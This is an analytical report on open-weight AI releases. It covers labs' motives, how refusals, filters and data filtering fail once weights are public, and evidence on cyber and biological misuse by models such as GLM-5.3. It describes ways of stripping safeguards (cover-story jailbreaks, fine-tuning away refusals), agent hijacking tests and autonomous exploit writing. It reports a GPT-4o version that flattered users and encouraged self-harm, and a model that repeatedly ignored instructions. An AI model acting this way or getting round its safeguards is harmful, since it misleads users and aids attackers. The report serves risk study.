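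Zuckerberg made this argument in his 2024 letter, but it has weakened since because Meta now sells access to models too. Muse Wonder starts at 20 cents per million tokens, and the full version costs up to $200 a month, according to TMTPost. If Meta opened it, hosting companies could offer the same model without paying to train it.

Open release also attracts developers. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’*, points out that Llama gave Meta influence over the tools and products that others built, even as closed rivals earned more. Nolan suggests that Meta returned to openness in August partly to regain momentum after disappointing models and partly to win political support. The title of Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) is blunter. A company that opens its models to catch up with rivals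 has less reason to continue once it succeeds.

Recruitment is another motive for open release. Researchers like to publish and to see others use their work, and Liang has said that giving back "attracts talent" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). This motive may last longer than the others, since a laboratory at the frontier still has to compete for staff. According to Huxiu, Liang told the investors in May that a stable team was the one interest DeepSeek could not give up.

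DeepSeek is unusual because it sells access to the models it gives away. Liang explained to the investors how this can work. DeepSeek sets its prices so that a new machine pays for itself in ten months, which Liang equates with earning about six times the cost. (The figures fit if a machine lasts five years, which is six times ten months.) Other companies run the same model less efficiently. Suppose processing some text costs DeepSeek $1 and an outside host $20. DeepSeek would charge about $6, so the host could not compete. If DeepSeek charged $100, the host could undercut it and still make a good profit.

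By this account, openness costs DeepSeek nothing as long as it accepts modest margins. Liang said that demand would hardly fall if DeepSeek doubled its prices, so the company is giving up some profit on purpose. The argument also depends on outside hosts staying inefficient, and DeepSeek may have helped them catch up by opening DeepInfer.

### How much the promises are worth

Rising training costs are the most obvious threat to these promises. An outside host pays only to run a model, while its developer also has to recover the cost of training it. When training is cheap, the developer can recover that cost from a modest margin or write it off as marketing. Each more expensive generation requires a wider margin, which makes it easier for outside hosts to undercut the developer. Liang's sixfold margin might not pay for a model on the scale of the largest American ones. DeepSeek would then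 have to choose between keeping its models smaller and charging more, and charging more would make withholding the weights attractive.

Investors can push the same way. DeepSeek refused outside money for years before its 2026 funding round, which valued it at about $52 billion, according to Reuters. Momentum Works reported that Liang personally put up 40% of the 50 billion yuan, which probably limits the other investors' influence. Liang also told them that a full turn to commerce was very distant, so they have little basis for objecting if it doesn't come soon. Meta's investors seem comfortable with closed models. The company's shares rose about 4% on the day it launched Muse Wonder, according to AsiaOne's *Meta releases Muse Wonder AI models to challenge Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). One day's trading is weak evidence, however, and shareholders may simply have liked a strong product.

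Governments can also prevent a company from keeping such a promise. In October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed requiring developers to get approval before sharing frontier models abroad, with automatic approval for open-source technologies. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#25)*, think the alarm about this is overblown but note that the government could later use such a framework to tighten control. They also describe an American order that keeps DeepSeek and its models out of federal civilian procurement. The order doesn't stop DeepSeek from publishing weights, but it reduces what the company can gain from doing so.

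OpenAI set a precedent for becoming less open as the technology grew stronger. Its founders said in 2015 that they would encourage researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Within weeks one of them, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email to the others that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI. OpenAI said publicly in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would reduce what it published. Sutskever's position was coherent, and it shows that developers can sincerely commit to openness while privately expecting to limit it later. Promises about AGI are especially vulnerable to this, because nobody making them has yet had an AGI to release.

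How firmly a safety condition holds depends on the people who apply it. Meta withheld Muse Spark in April on safety grounds and opened a later version in October after additional safety training. The training may explain the decision, but the commercial situation had also changed, since Muse Wonder was ready to take over as the product. Outsiders cannot easily tell which reason mattered more.

A company can drop a promise to open its models at any time, as Meta did in 2026 and might do again, but it cannot undo a release. The promises are therefore unreliable for anyone building a business on the next open model, and they offer little reassurance to anyone who hopes developers will stop in time. A single company can put a given capability into circulation. Suppose six companies reach that capability and each has an 80% chance of withholding it. If they decide independently, the chance that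 all six withhold it is 0.8^6, or about 26%. In practice their decisions would not be independent, since a serious incident or a government order could stop several at once, and one company's release could prompt others to follow.

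## What happens to safeguards once weights are public

Developers train some safeguards into a model's weights and run others on their servers. Once a developer publishes the weights, the server-side safeguards no longer cover downloaded copies, and whoever downloads the weights decides whether to keep the trained-in ones.

| Safeguard | Where it works | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Training the model to refuse | In the weights | Lasts until someone trains it away |
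| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | In the weights | Lasts until someone teaches the model that material |
| Filters on requests and answers | Around the model | Optional for whoever runs the model |
| Monitoring and account bans | Around the model | The developer can no longer do either |
| Correcting or withdrawing the model | Around the model | Affects only people who accept the change |

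A filter is a separate program that checks requests before they reach the model, or answers before they reach the user. Every request to the developer's servers has to pass through it, but people who run their own copy of the model can choose not to run the filter. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes such filters as valuable to publish alongside a model but trivial to disable. They still help businesses that want to prevent accidents, and they may deter unsophisticated criminals.

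### Why refusals do not last

A model picks up most of its knowledge early in training, from huge amounts of text. The developer later trains it to decline certain requests, which changes how it responds but leaves most of the knowledge in place. Fine-tuning can therefore reverse the change with far less data and computing power than the original training took. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal require more resources.

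Removing safeguards from open-weight models is currently cheap. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested nine kinds of tampering on 21 open-weight models, five of which other researchers had specially hardened. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complied and how specific and convincing the answer was. It counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general knowledge test, because a badly damaged model is of little use to a criminal even if it complies. Every model scored above 0.74 under the attack that worked best on it. Most of the models had at most 8 billion parameters, but a 70-billion-parameter model tested separately reached 0.93.

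Once one skilled person or team has removed a model's refusals and uploaded the result, people who couldn't have done it themselves can use it. Petropoulos, Özcan and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face hosts thousands of such versions of advanced open models, including hundreds based on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Refusals can also weaken by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that training a model on harmless data for an ordinary purpose made it more willing to answer harmful requests.

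### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, examined how well GLM-5.2's refusals work when nobody has tampered with them. It downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own servers without adding filters, as a private user might.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) tested models with 30 requests for help with hacking, including sabotage and evading security software, each with a stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. CAISI made the requests plainly, then repeated them with a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. For each model it used whichever of 30 public jailbreaks worked best. GLM-5.2 refused most of the requests both times, and the jailbreak tended to make its answers less detailed.

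GLM-5.2 behaved very differently as an agent, carrying out a task itself with software tools. In ten tasks, CAISI gave it a flawed version of the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, along with the patch that fixes the flaw, and told it to build the most powerful attack it could. CAISI counted how many turns each model took, up to 300, before it refused or a filter stopped it, and GLM-5.2 never refused. CAISI concluded that the safeguards do not fully prevent help with hacking when a request isn't framed as openly malicious. Such requests are hard for any model to judge, because a security researcher who wants to know how serious a flaw is would set the same task. The developer of a closed model can at least check who the customer is and what else they have asked for.

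In biology, CAISI measured how often models answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct. GLM-5.2 answered more often and in more detail than the American models, though less often than the other Chinese models. CAISI tested the American models as released to the public, with any filters their developers had added. Those filters may explain part of the difference, and the American models would lose them too if their developers published the weights.

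CAISI calls its results a lower bound on how easy the model is to misuse, because it used only prompts and did not test a version with the refusals removed. The results are therefore some evidence about casual misuse but little evidence about what a determined user could get from the model.

Safeguards that protect the user should hold up better, because the person running the model has no reason to remove them. CAISI also tested agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or document that the model reads while working for someone else. None of 31 public attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. Attackers can still study the published weights to look for weaknesses.

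### Filtering the training data

If refusals fail because the model still has the dangerous knowledge, a developer can try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues did this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) with biology that could help someone make a weapon. A program searched every training document for terms from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". In one version, the team removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was between 8% and 10% of the total. In another, a small language model rechecked some of the flagged documents so that harmless ones could stay. That check used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

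The team trained several models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them on harmless questions that stand in for weapons knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on these questions and about as well on unrelated subjects. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing biology, but the models were still resistant after 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

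That is a big relative improvement, but such an attack still costs little. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that anyone with suitable training data could reverse the safeguard for under $100 of computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect the data to be the real obstacle. They note that the biology material and test questions they used came from a collection that cost more than $200,000 to make, and genuinely dangerous material could be harder to assemble, though nobody has measured how much harder.

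Filtering also fails when the user supplies the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models a scientific abstract containing the answer to each question, and the models answered well. The researchers point out that a person can also find any material a search engine can, so the model adds little in such cases. But a model might find and combine sources better than a novice could.

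Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies such as producing abusive content, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. Its success may also depend on the details, since Casper and colleagues cite a test in which filtering did not work for gpt-oss. They leave open whether it can work for hacking. Attackers and defenders need similar skills, so a developer that removed everything useful to an attacker could end up with a model that is worse at programming.

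Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering on protein language models, which learn from protein sequences instead of text. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, and some already leave viruses out of the training data. The team trained models of up to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Filtering had more effect as the models grew. At predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, the filtered models gained only 36% as much from the increase in size as the unfiltered ones did. On other proteins, they gained just as much. But further training restored the lost performance in every case, and the most expensive recovery cost $47 to $79.

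Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out the unwanted material and also trained the model against it. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that adjusted the weights in the opposite direction from normal, making the model worse at predicting medical text. A model with about 1 billion parameters trained this way needed 20 times as much medical text as one trained with filtering alone to catch up with an unfiltered model. The smallest model they tried needed only three times as much, so the method may work better at larger scale.

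Even after a twentyfold increase, however, the attack needs very little compute. The attack on the largest model used 2.09 million tokens. That would take one H100, a common data-centre chip, about 40 seconds, using the usual rule of thumb of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token and the efficiency Maiwald and colleagues assume. The method would have to be vastly more effective on frontier models to stop anyone who already had the right data.

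### Training for tamper resistance

Developers can also try to make a finished model more resistant to attack. Some methods simulate an attack during training and adjust the weights so that the attack makes little progress. Another, called circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of harmful material.

Hossain and colleagues applied seven such defences to three models and found that none withstood the full set of attacks. One defence, TAR, lowered the average harm score on one model from 0.85 to 0.79 but had no effect on the other two. A hardened model that TAR's developers had published did somewhat better under the worst attack. But it scored about 18% on the general knowledge test, compared with 45% for the original, so few people would choose to use it.

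The defences did better against weak attacks. When Hossain and colleagues limited the attacker to 64 training steps and made only 2% of the data harmful, a carefully tuned defence cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07. Such defences might therefore protect a company that trains a model on data it hasn't checked properly. Published claims that a defence resists deliberate attackers need independent testing. Casper and colleagues found that researchers often report resistance to thousands of training steps or more, while outside teams usually break the same kinds of defences within several hundred.

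Combining defences helps to some extent. O'Brien and colleagues found that circuit breaking stopped filtered models from using dangerous information from a text they were given. But no combination worked against an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information.

### Holding back the riskiest parts

A developer could also publish most of a model and withhold the dangerous parts. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes a method that adds small modules to each layer of a network, one for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on virology papers, the virology module always learns from them, while the rest of the network learns from them only some of the time. Most of the virology knowledge therefore ends up in that module, which the developer can later remove.

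The researchers tested removable modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. Removing a module worked about as well as leaving the subject out of the training data, in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. The advantage over filtering the data is that one training run produces both a full model for approved users and a restricted one for everyone else. Anthropic collaborated on the research, and its post *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes the aim as limiting risky abilities while letting trusted users keep them.

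Some knowledge still ends up in the main network. In a trial with children's stories, removing a topic's module left the model about as good at that topic as an ordinary model that had completed 61% of its training, probably because stories on different topics have much in common. Hacking and ordinary programming also overlap, so some hacking knowledge may remain too. Roland and colleagues tried to restore the removed ability with only about half a million tokens, and expect that an attacker with more data or computing power could regain part of it.

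Another approach is to publish some of a model's layers and keep the rest on the developer's servers. Such a model is no longer open-weight, because nobody else can run it without the developer, and it runs more slowly because the two parts must constantly communicate. Casper and colleagues add that attackers can easily reconstruct the private part if it is small, and that nobody knows how much a developer would have to hold back to prevent this.

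### What can and cannot be undone

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. It could not have done the same with the larger gpt-oss model, which people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper.

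After an open release, the developer can still publish a corrected version, hosts can delist the flawed one, and better models can eventually draw most users away. These remedies help with accidental harm, because an honest business usually wants the correction, but they do little about someone who wants the old model because of its flaw.

The danger from a released model can also change over time. Its ability to exploit a known software flaw matters less once people install the patch, whereas knowledge of how to make a biological virus more dangerous stays useful much longer. Others may also make the model more capable through further training or better tools. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public, and calls for tools to trace harmful models in circulation.

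### How much proof to require before release

A simple calculation shows why irreversibility justifies more testing. Suppose a further round of tests would reliably detect a serious danger. The tests are worth doing if p × H is greater than c, where p is the probability that the model is dangerous, H is the net harm it would cause if it were, and c is the loss from the delay. Suppose also that p is 2% and c is 5 units, whether or not the model can be withdrawn. If the developer can withdraw it after 150 units of harm, the expected harm is 3 units and the tests aren't worth the delay. If nobody can withdraw it and the harm reaches 1,000 units, the expected harm is 20 units and the tests are well worth the delay.

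*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Zhipu, similarly argues that an open model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. It says developers should judge an open model by what a well-resourced attacker could turn it into. The framework sorts models into three zones. Green models are safe enough to publish even if someone removes their safeguards, yellow models call for restricted or gradual access, and developers should not release red models.

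They cite Zhipu's own GLM-5.3 as an example of gradual release. Security partners tested it first, then the public could use it, and the weights came last. A developer can reverse any step before it publishes the weights, so it can learn from each one and still change its mind. But a trial with the filters on shows little about what people will do without them. Developers also have to test altered versions of the model, and few do. Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release.

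Özcan and colleagues take a stricter view in *Beyond the Binary*, arguing that a model that cannot be released safely should not be released. Taken literally, this would rule out almost any capable open model, because tests can find dangerous modifications but can never prove that there are none. A more practical standard is marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools. By this standard, a model that only repeats freely available information adds little risk, even if its safeguards fail.

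Marginal risk has a weakness as a standard, because every open release permanently raises the baseline for the next one. If each of ten models is slightly more dangerous than the one before, each may pass the comparison even though the tenth would have failed against the first. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend that developers also regularly review the total increase in risk. Developers could do this by comparing each new model with those available at a fixed earlier date as well as with the latest rival.

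## How much open models add to cyber and biological misuse

The marginal risk of releasing an open model is the harm the release adds. It excludes crimes that people could have committed anyway with a search engine, a hired specialist or an older model. To estimate it, Kapoor and colleagues ask which threat the release might worsen, what people can already do, which defences exist, what the model adds, how easily defenders could adapt and what the estimate assumes. In 2024 they found the research on cyberattacks and biological weapons too incomplete to say how much open models added to either. There is now much better evidence on cyberattacks, but still little on biological weapons.

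Suppose an industry suffers 1,000 attempted break-ins a year and 2% succeed, for a total of 20. If the release of a model led to 500 more attempts and raised the success rate to 3%, the total would be 45. If defenders also used the model to fix flaws and brought the rate back down to 2%, the total would be 30. The marginal risk would then be 10 break-ins a year, even if criminals had used the model in all 30. It would be negative if defenders brought the total below 20.

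How much an open model adds to misuse depends on who the attacker is, which safety tests often leave vague. Zhang proposes describing attackers by their technical skill, knowledge of the subject, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. A foreign intelligence service already has people who can write attacks, so a model mostly saves it labour. A lone beginner may lack so much else that the model isn't enough. Attackers in between probably gain the most, such as a fraud gang with money, servers and patience but nobody who can break into a well-secured network.

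### What open models could do before GLM-5.3

Until mid-2026, attackers who wanted a strong AI agent had to use a closed one. Some did, including criminals and spies who Anthropic says used Claude, but they had to keep getting new accounts, and the developer kept a record of what they typed. The security researcher Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the risk of exposure limited attackers' use of AI, and that GLM-5.2 removed this risk in June because a group could run the model on its own server. An open model therefore adds risk partly by giving attackers privacy, and it can do so even if it is somewhat worse than a closed model they could already use.

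Kimi K3 followed in July. The British and American testing institutes assessed it before Moonshot published the weights. NIST reports that it reached step 17 on average in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack, and it finished in one of ten attempts. The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it to and had already given it access.

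Kimi K3 was much weaker at writing exploits (working attacks on software flaws). On ExploitBench, which tests models on 41 Chrome flaws, it never fully took over a target, though it scored 32% to GLM-5.2's 24%. So in early August an attacker could already download a model that moved competently through a badly defended network, but not one that could reliably write serious attacks on well-tested software.

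### What GLM-5.3 added

Zhipu trained GLM-5.3 to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. The company announced the model on 14 August and published the weights two weeks later. Three organisations have released detailed scores. Zhipu's scores, reported by the journalists Baptista and Chen, compare GLM-5.3 with Anthropic's Mythos 5, which only vetted organisations can use. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, and Anthropic followed on 29 September. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) compares the last two assessments.

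| Test | Tester | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | Zhipu | 84.5% | 83.8% (Mythos 5) |
| Writing exploits (ExploitBench) | Zhipu | 54.4% | 78.0% (Mythos 5) |
| Attack tasks completed in two hours | Zhipu | 105 | 181 (Mythos 5) |
| Attack tasks completed in six hours | Zhipu | 130 | 247 (Mythos 5) |
| ExploitBench, with partial credit | CAISI | 61.1% | 100% (best American score) |
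| ExploitGym | CAISI | 9.4% | 44.4% (best American score) |
| ExploitBench, complete exploits only | Anthropic | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 (Mythos Preview) |
| Full takeover of open-source programs | Anthropic | 4% of 100 tasks | 6% (Mythos Preview) |

GLM-5.3 was about as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws but clearly worse at turning them into attacks. It also gained less from extra time, completing 25 more tasks between the second hour and the sixth, while Mythos 5 completed 66 more.

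CAISI found a wide gap between GLM-5.3 and the best American models of September, while Anthropic found almost none between GLM-5.3 and a model it had announced in April. Vonk points out that they also count differently. CAISI takes the best of three attempts at each task and gives credit for partial progress, while Anthropic scores each attempt separately and counts only finished exploits. The results are consistent if GLM-5.3 had roughly caught up with the best models of April, and newer models had since surpassed those. CAISI estimates that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, at the short end of the range of cyber lags that UK AISI found in July.

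GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts, or 12.2%, against 13.7% for Mythos Preview. That difference is too small to rank the two models. The 12.2% is an average across the benchmark, so the chance of exploiting a particular flaw could be much higher or lower. If Anthropic made ten attempts at each of the benchmark's 41 flaws, the 50 successes could come from as few as five flaws that GLM-5.3 exploited every time, while it failed on the other 36. How the successes were distributed would matter a lot to an attacker who needs to get into one particular program.

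Still, GLM-5.3 was a large advance over earlier open models. GLM-5.2 scored zero on Anthropic's test with open-source programs, as did Claude Opus 4.6. Japan's AI Safety Institute found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). In tests by the security company Irregular, GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had seen from an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions, which would be a nuisance to criminals and a danger to honest users.

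An Anthropic researcher also set GLM-5.3 to work on a copy of a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Zhipu's prices, the computing would have cost $20.40. Specialists chose the targets and judged the results in both cases, so the sessions are better evidence of how much labour the models save an expert than of what they offer a beginner.

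### The safeguard tests, and Anthropic's interest in them

Anthropic tried three ways around GLM-5.3's refusals, 50 times each, in a simulated world. A cover story worked 64% of the time. Two methods that require more control over the model worked 92% and 100% of the time. The most thorough method, changing the model's weights, cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing. Anthropic estimates that an experienced team could do it for about $1,200. The altered model refused at most 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from over 90%, and did no worse on science questions. Other people put altered versions online within days of the model's release.

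Fasano and colleagues, who ran the study, write that these attacks failed against Claude with its safeguards on. Only the cover story allows a like-for-like comparison between Claude and Zhipu's model. Customers cannot try the other two attacks on Claude, because Anthropic's service doesn't allow one and the other requires the weights. The contrast still matters for marginal risk, because attackers face the same limits. But a Claude model with public weights would not have these limits, so the 92% and 100% figures are weak evidence about whether Zhipu trained its model carelessly.

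Anthropic sells closed models, and GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor. Vonk notes that the study ends with a call for governments to test GLM-5.3's successors, which could reflect real concern and also suit the company. OpenAI has a similar interest. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with near-frontier hacking skills three days after GLM-5.3's launch. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to discount its phrase "without meaningful safeguards", given that Zhipu says it spent two weeks on testing and hardening. It is a much weaker reason to doubt the scores, because CAISI, Japan's institute and Irregular also found the model strong, and Zhipu itself delayed the weights because of the model's hacking skill.

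### Attacks on record

Criminals and spies have used open models, but the known cases are modest. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, reported malicious software that used Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5-Coder to write commands for infected government computers. CERT-UA linked the software to a Russian military hacking group. The commands were simple enough for any competent programmer to write, so the model probably added little.

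A month later, the security firm ESET announced it had found the first AI-powered ransomware, built around the smaller gpt-oss model. The ransomware turned out to be a prototype by researchers at New York University. Early reports can therefore overstate misuse of open models as well as miss it.

It is unclear whether the attack on Taiwan's government involved an open-weight model. In August 2026, researchers at the security company Dream found that the attack was automated and used "open-source AI agents", according to Axios. Such agents can also run on closed models. If the attacker did use an open-weight model, it cannot have been a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3, because Zhipu had not yet published the weights.

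Closed models have also played a part in serious incidents, including a breach at Hugging Face that, according to Axios, involved OpenAI's models. An open release should therefore be compared with a world in which closed models sometimes cause or assist attacks and their developers sometimes catch them.

### What the missing catastrophe shows

In early October, more than a month after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert argued that little had visibly changed. GLM-5.3 had reached the level of ability that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview, but no wave of unprecedented attacks had followed. Lambert concluded that an accidental open release of Mythos in April would have left the world "more or less fine", with more incidents but an acceleration rather than a sudden change in kind. Lambert thought that people who had predicted a disaster had in effect made a testable forecast,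 and that it was failing.

People in the industry gave the name Black October to a rush of critical flaws in widely used software, including GitLab. The cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by the earlier argument but is "nervous about it" and no longer sure that "fine" is the right word. Lambert, who isn't a security specialist, gives more credit to people who had predicted a long period of instability.

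None of this ties a major attack to an open model. In his account of October, Lambert doesn't link GitLab's flaws or the Binance theft to one. A newly disclosed flaw is also often a success for defenders, who found it and can now fix it. Attackers also need more than an exploit to do harm. Lambert describes a test in which Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. A real attacker would still have to get the right people to visit the page.

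The lack of known attacks is stronger evidence against harms that the public would be more likely to hear about. Suppose there is initially a 50% chance that open models are causing some kind of harm. If that harm were a collapse of hospitals and power grids, there might be a 95% chance of hearing about it within two months, so hearing nothing in that time would lower the probability of harm to about 5%. If it were a moderate rise in ordinary computer break-ins, the chance that anyone would publicly trace them to an open model might be only 20%, so hearing nothing would lower the probability only to about 44%.

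Lambert's argument is therefore much stronger against the most dramatic predictions than against more modest ones. Tracing an attack to an open model is particularly difficult because no developer has a record of the model's use, and the attack code may not show which model wrote it. Intruders can also stay hidden in a network for months. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI considers comparable to Mythos 5 in cyber ability, had been available for only a month by early December, too short a time to conclude much from its record.

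### Defenders use the same models

Zhipu presents GLM-5.3 as a tool for defence. It says its models found 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, including operating systems, browsers and network software, some of them about 40 years old. SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026) describes 1,097 of the flaws as medium to high severity, while Axios describes over 1,000 as high or critical, so it is unclear how many were urgent. These are the company's own figures. Attackers can still use a flaw until someone fixes it. Zhipu has also offered to scan the code of open-source projects, whose volunteer maintainers seldom have security staff.

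Open models can help defenders investigate attacks. When Hugging Face investigated its breach, the safeguards on American models blocked its request for help, so it used GLM-5.2, an open model. Defenders with special access to closed models don't have this problem, but most defenders don't have that access.

Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues in general terms that defenders can have the advantage over attackers. Defenders far outnumber attackers, have far more computing power, and control the software, which they can check before release. Skilled attackers can already get into almost any organisation, so they have less to gain from AI. AI that writes convincing scam messages has existed for years without transforming crime. Saxe thinks the outcome depends on who adopts the tools faster, and wants American companies to release more open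 models and widen access to closed ones. But in June Saxe had also expected attackers to automate their work with open models within the year.

Zhang is less optimistic, because an attacker needs only one way in while a defender has to cover all of them, and because AI tools still make too many mistakes for defenders to trust them with their most important systems. Zhang also cites an early poll in which experts leaned towards the view that attackers would benefit more in the short term. A comparison that counts only the attacks a release adds should also count only the fixes it adds. Anthropic's partners had been finding flaws with Mythos Preview since April, so some of the flaws that Zhipu's models found might have been discovered anyway. The defenders who benefit most from open models are those whom the closed programmes leave out.

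### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI ran the most relevant biological test of an open model on its own gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. OpenAI removed the model's refusals through further training, then trained it on biology tasks related to creating threats, with web browsing available. It trained another version to solve hacking puzzles. It then compared the altered models with other open models and with o3, one of its best closed models at the time.

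The attacker in this design is unusually capable, with OpenAI's staff and training methods. If that attacker gained little, a weaker one would probably gain less.

The altered gpt-oss did worse than o3, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger. Compared with other open models, the altered model might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI counted these results in favour of release. On questions about practical laboratory know-how and troubleshooting, gpt-oss scored only 1.2 percentage points below o3, according to Zhang, and DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate of expert performance.

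The comparison with o3 was reassuring mainly because OpenAI considered o3 safe enough; the gap between gpt-oss and o3 added little reassurance. OpenAI's "High" level is also a kind of marginal-risk test. A model reaches it if it gives people with basic training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed, whereas a baseline of other open models can rise with each release.

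### Newer evidence on biology

Closed models surpassed o3 almost immediately. OpenAI released GPT-5 two days after gpt-oss and treated GPT-5 as having reached the "High" level, without definite proof that it had. Zhang reports that in February 2026 Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction, and warned that ruling out the next level might soon be impossible. Both companies responded with stronger safeguards on their servers, which developers of open models cannot rely on.

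Open models have since caught up with some of those closed models in general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI also treated as "High" in biology. CAISI did not check GLM-5.2's biology answers, so the two may not be equally good at biology, but the gpt-oss result is no longer a good guide to the best open models. A developer releasing one today would need to repeat the test with a newer comparison.

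A model that answers every question correctly may still add little to biological misuse if the hard part is the laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested this with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the internet, and the others could use only the internet. They attempted harmless tasks similar to those needed to build a virus. About 5% of the AI group and 7% of the internet-only group completed the core sequence, so AI made no detectable difference to completion. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but not by enough to rule out chance.

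The trial is more direct evidence than any quiz, and it suggests that high quiz scores overstate the danger from beginners. But so few people finished that it could easily have missed a moderate effect, and the models were from mid-2025. It also provides little evidence about a trained biologist who needs help with one difficult step, and the marginal risk from giving such an attacker open models is not known.

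### Why patches help less in biology

When someone finds a flaw in a browser, the browser's developer can write one fix and send it to hundreds of millions of computers at almost no extra cost. A model that finds flaws therefore helps remove the same weaknesses it could exploit.

A published patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and GLM-5.3-Flash's $20.40 attack began with a Chrome flaw that was already known. Open models are probably most dangerous in the days or weeks between a patch's release and its installation. That period may last years for hospitals and factories, which often run old equipment that they update slowly or not at all.

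Biology has no close equivalent to a software patch. Protecting people from a new disease means developing a vaccine, testing it, manufacturing it and persuading people to take it. This process was faster for COVID-19 than ever before, but it still took almost eleven months from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence to the first approval of a thoroughly tested vaccine. Millions of people were infected in the meantime. A model that identified a dangerous weakness in human immunity would not make that weakness easier to remove.

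Companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders and customers, cities can monitor sewage for new diseases, and governments can stockpile masks and improve ventilation. AI can also help to design vaccines. But most of these defences require physical goods and years of public spending, whereas anyone can copy a model in hours. The same uncertainty about marginal risk therefore justifies more caution in biology than in cyber. If releasing a model proved to be a mistake, the result in cyber would probably be expensive repairs, but in biology people could die before any remedy was available.

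## Whom withholding a model delays

Developers that withhold a dangerous model usually argue that doing so buys time. The argument has three premises:

1. Restricting the model delays people who would misuse it.
2. Defenders use the delay to protect themselves and others.
3. The harm avoided is greater than the benefit lost.

When a developer withholds a model, a foreign intelligence service may be able to steal the weights or buy access through a middleman, while a small hospital has to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes this problem mathematically and finds that restriction can delay defenders more than it delays attackers.

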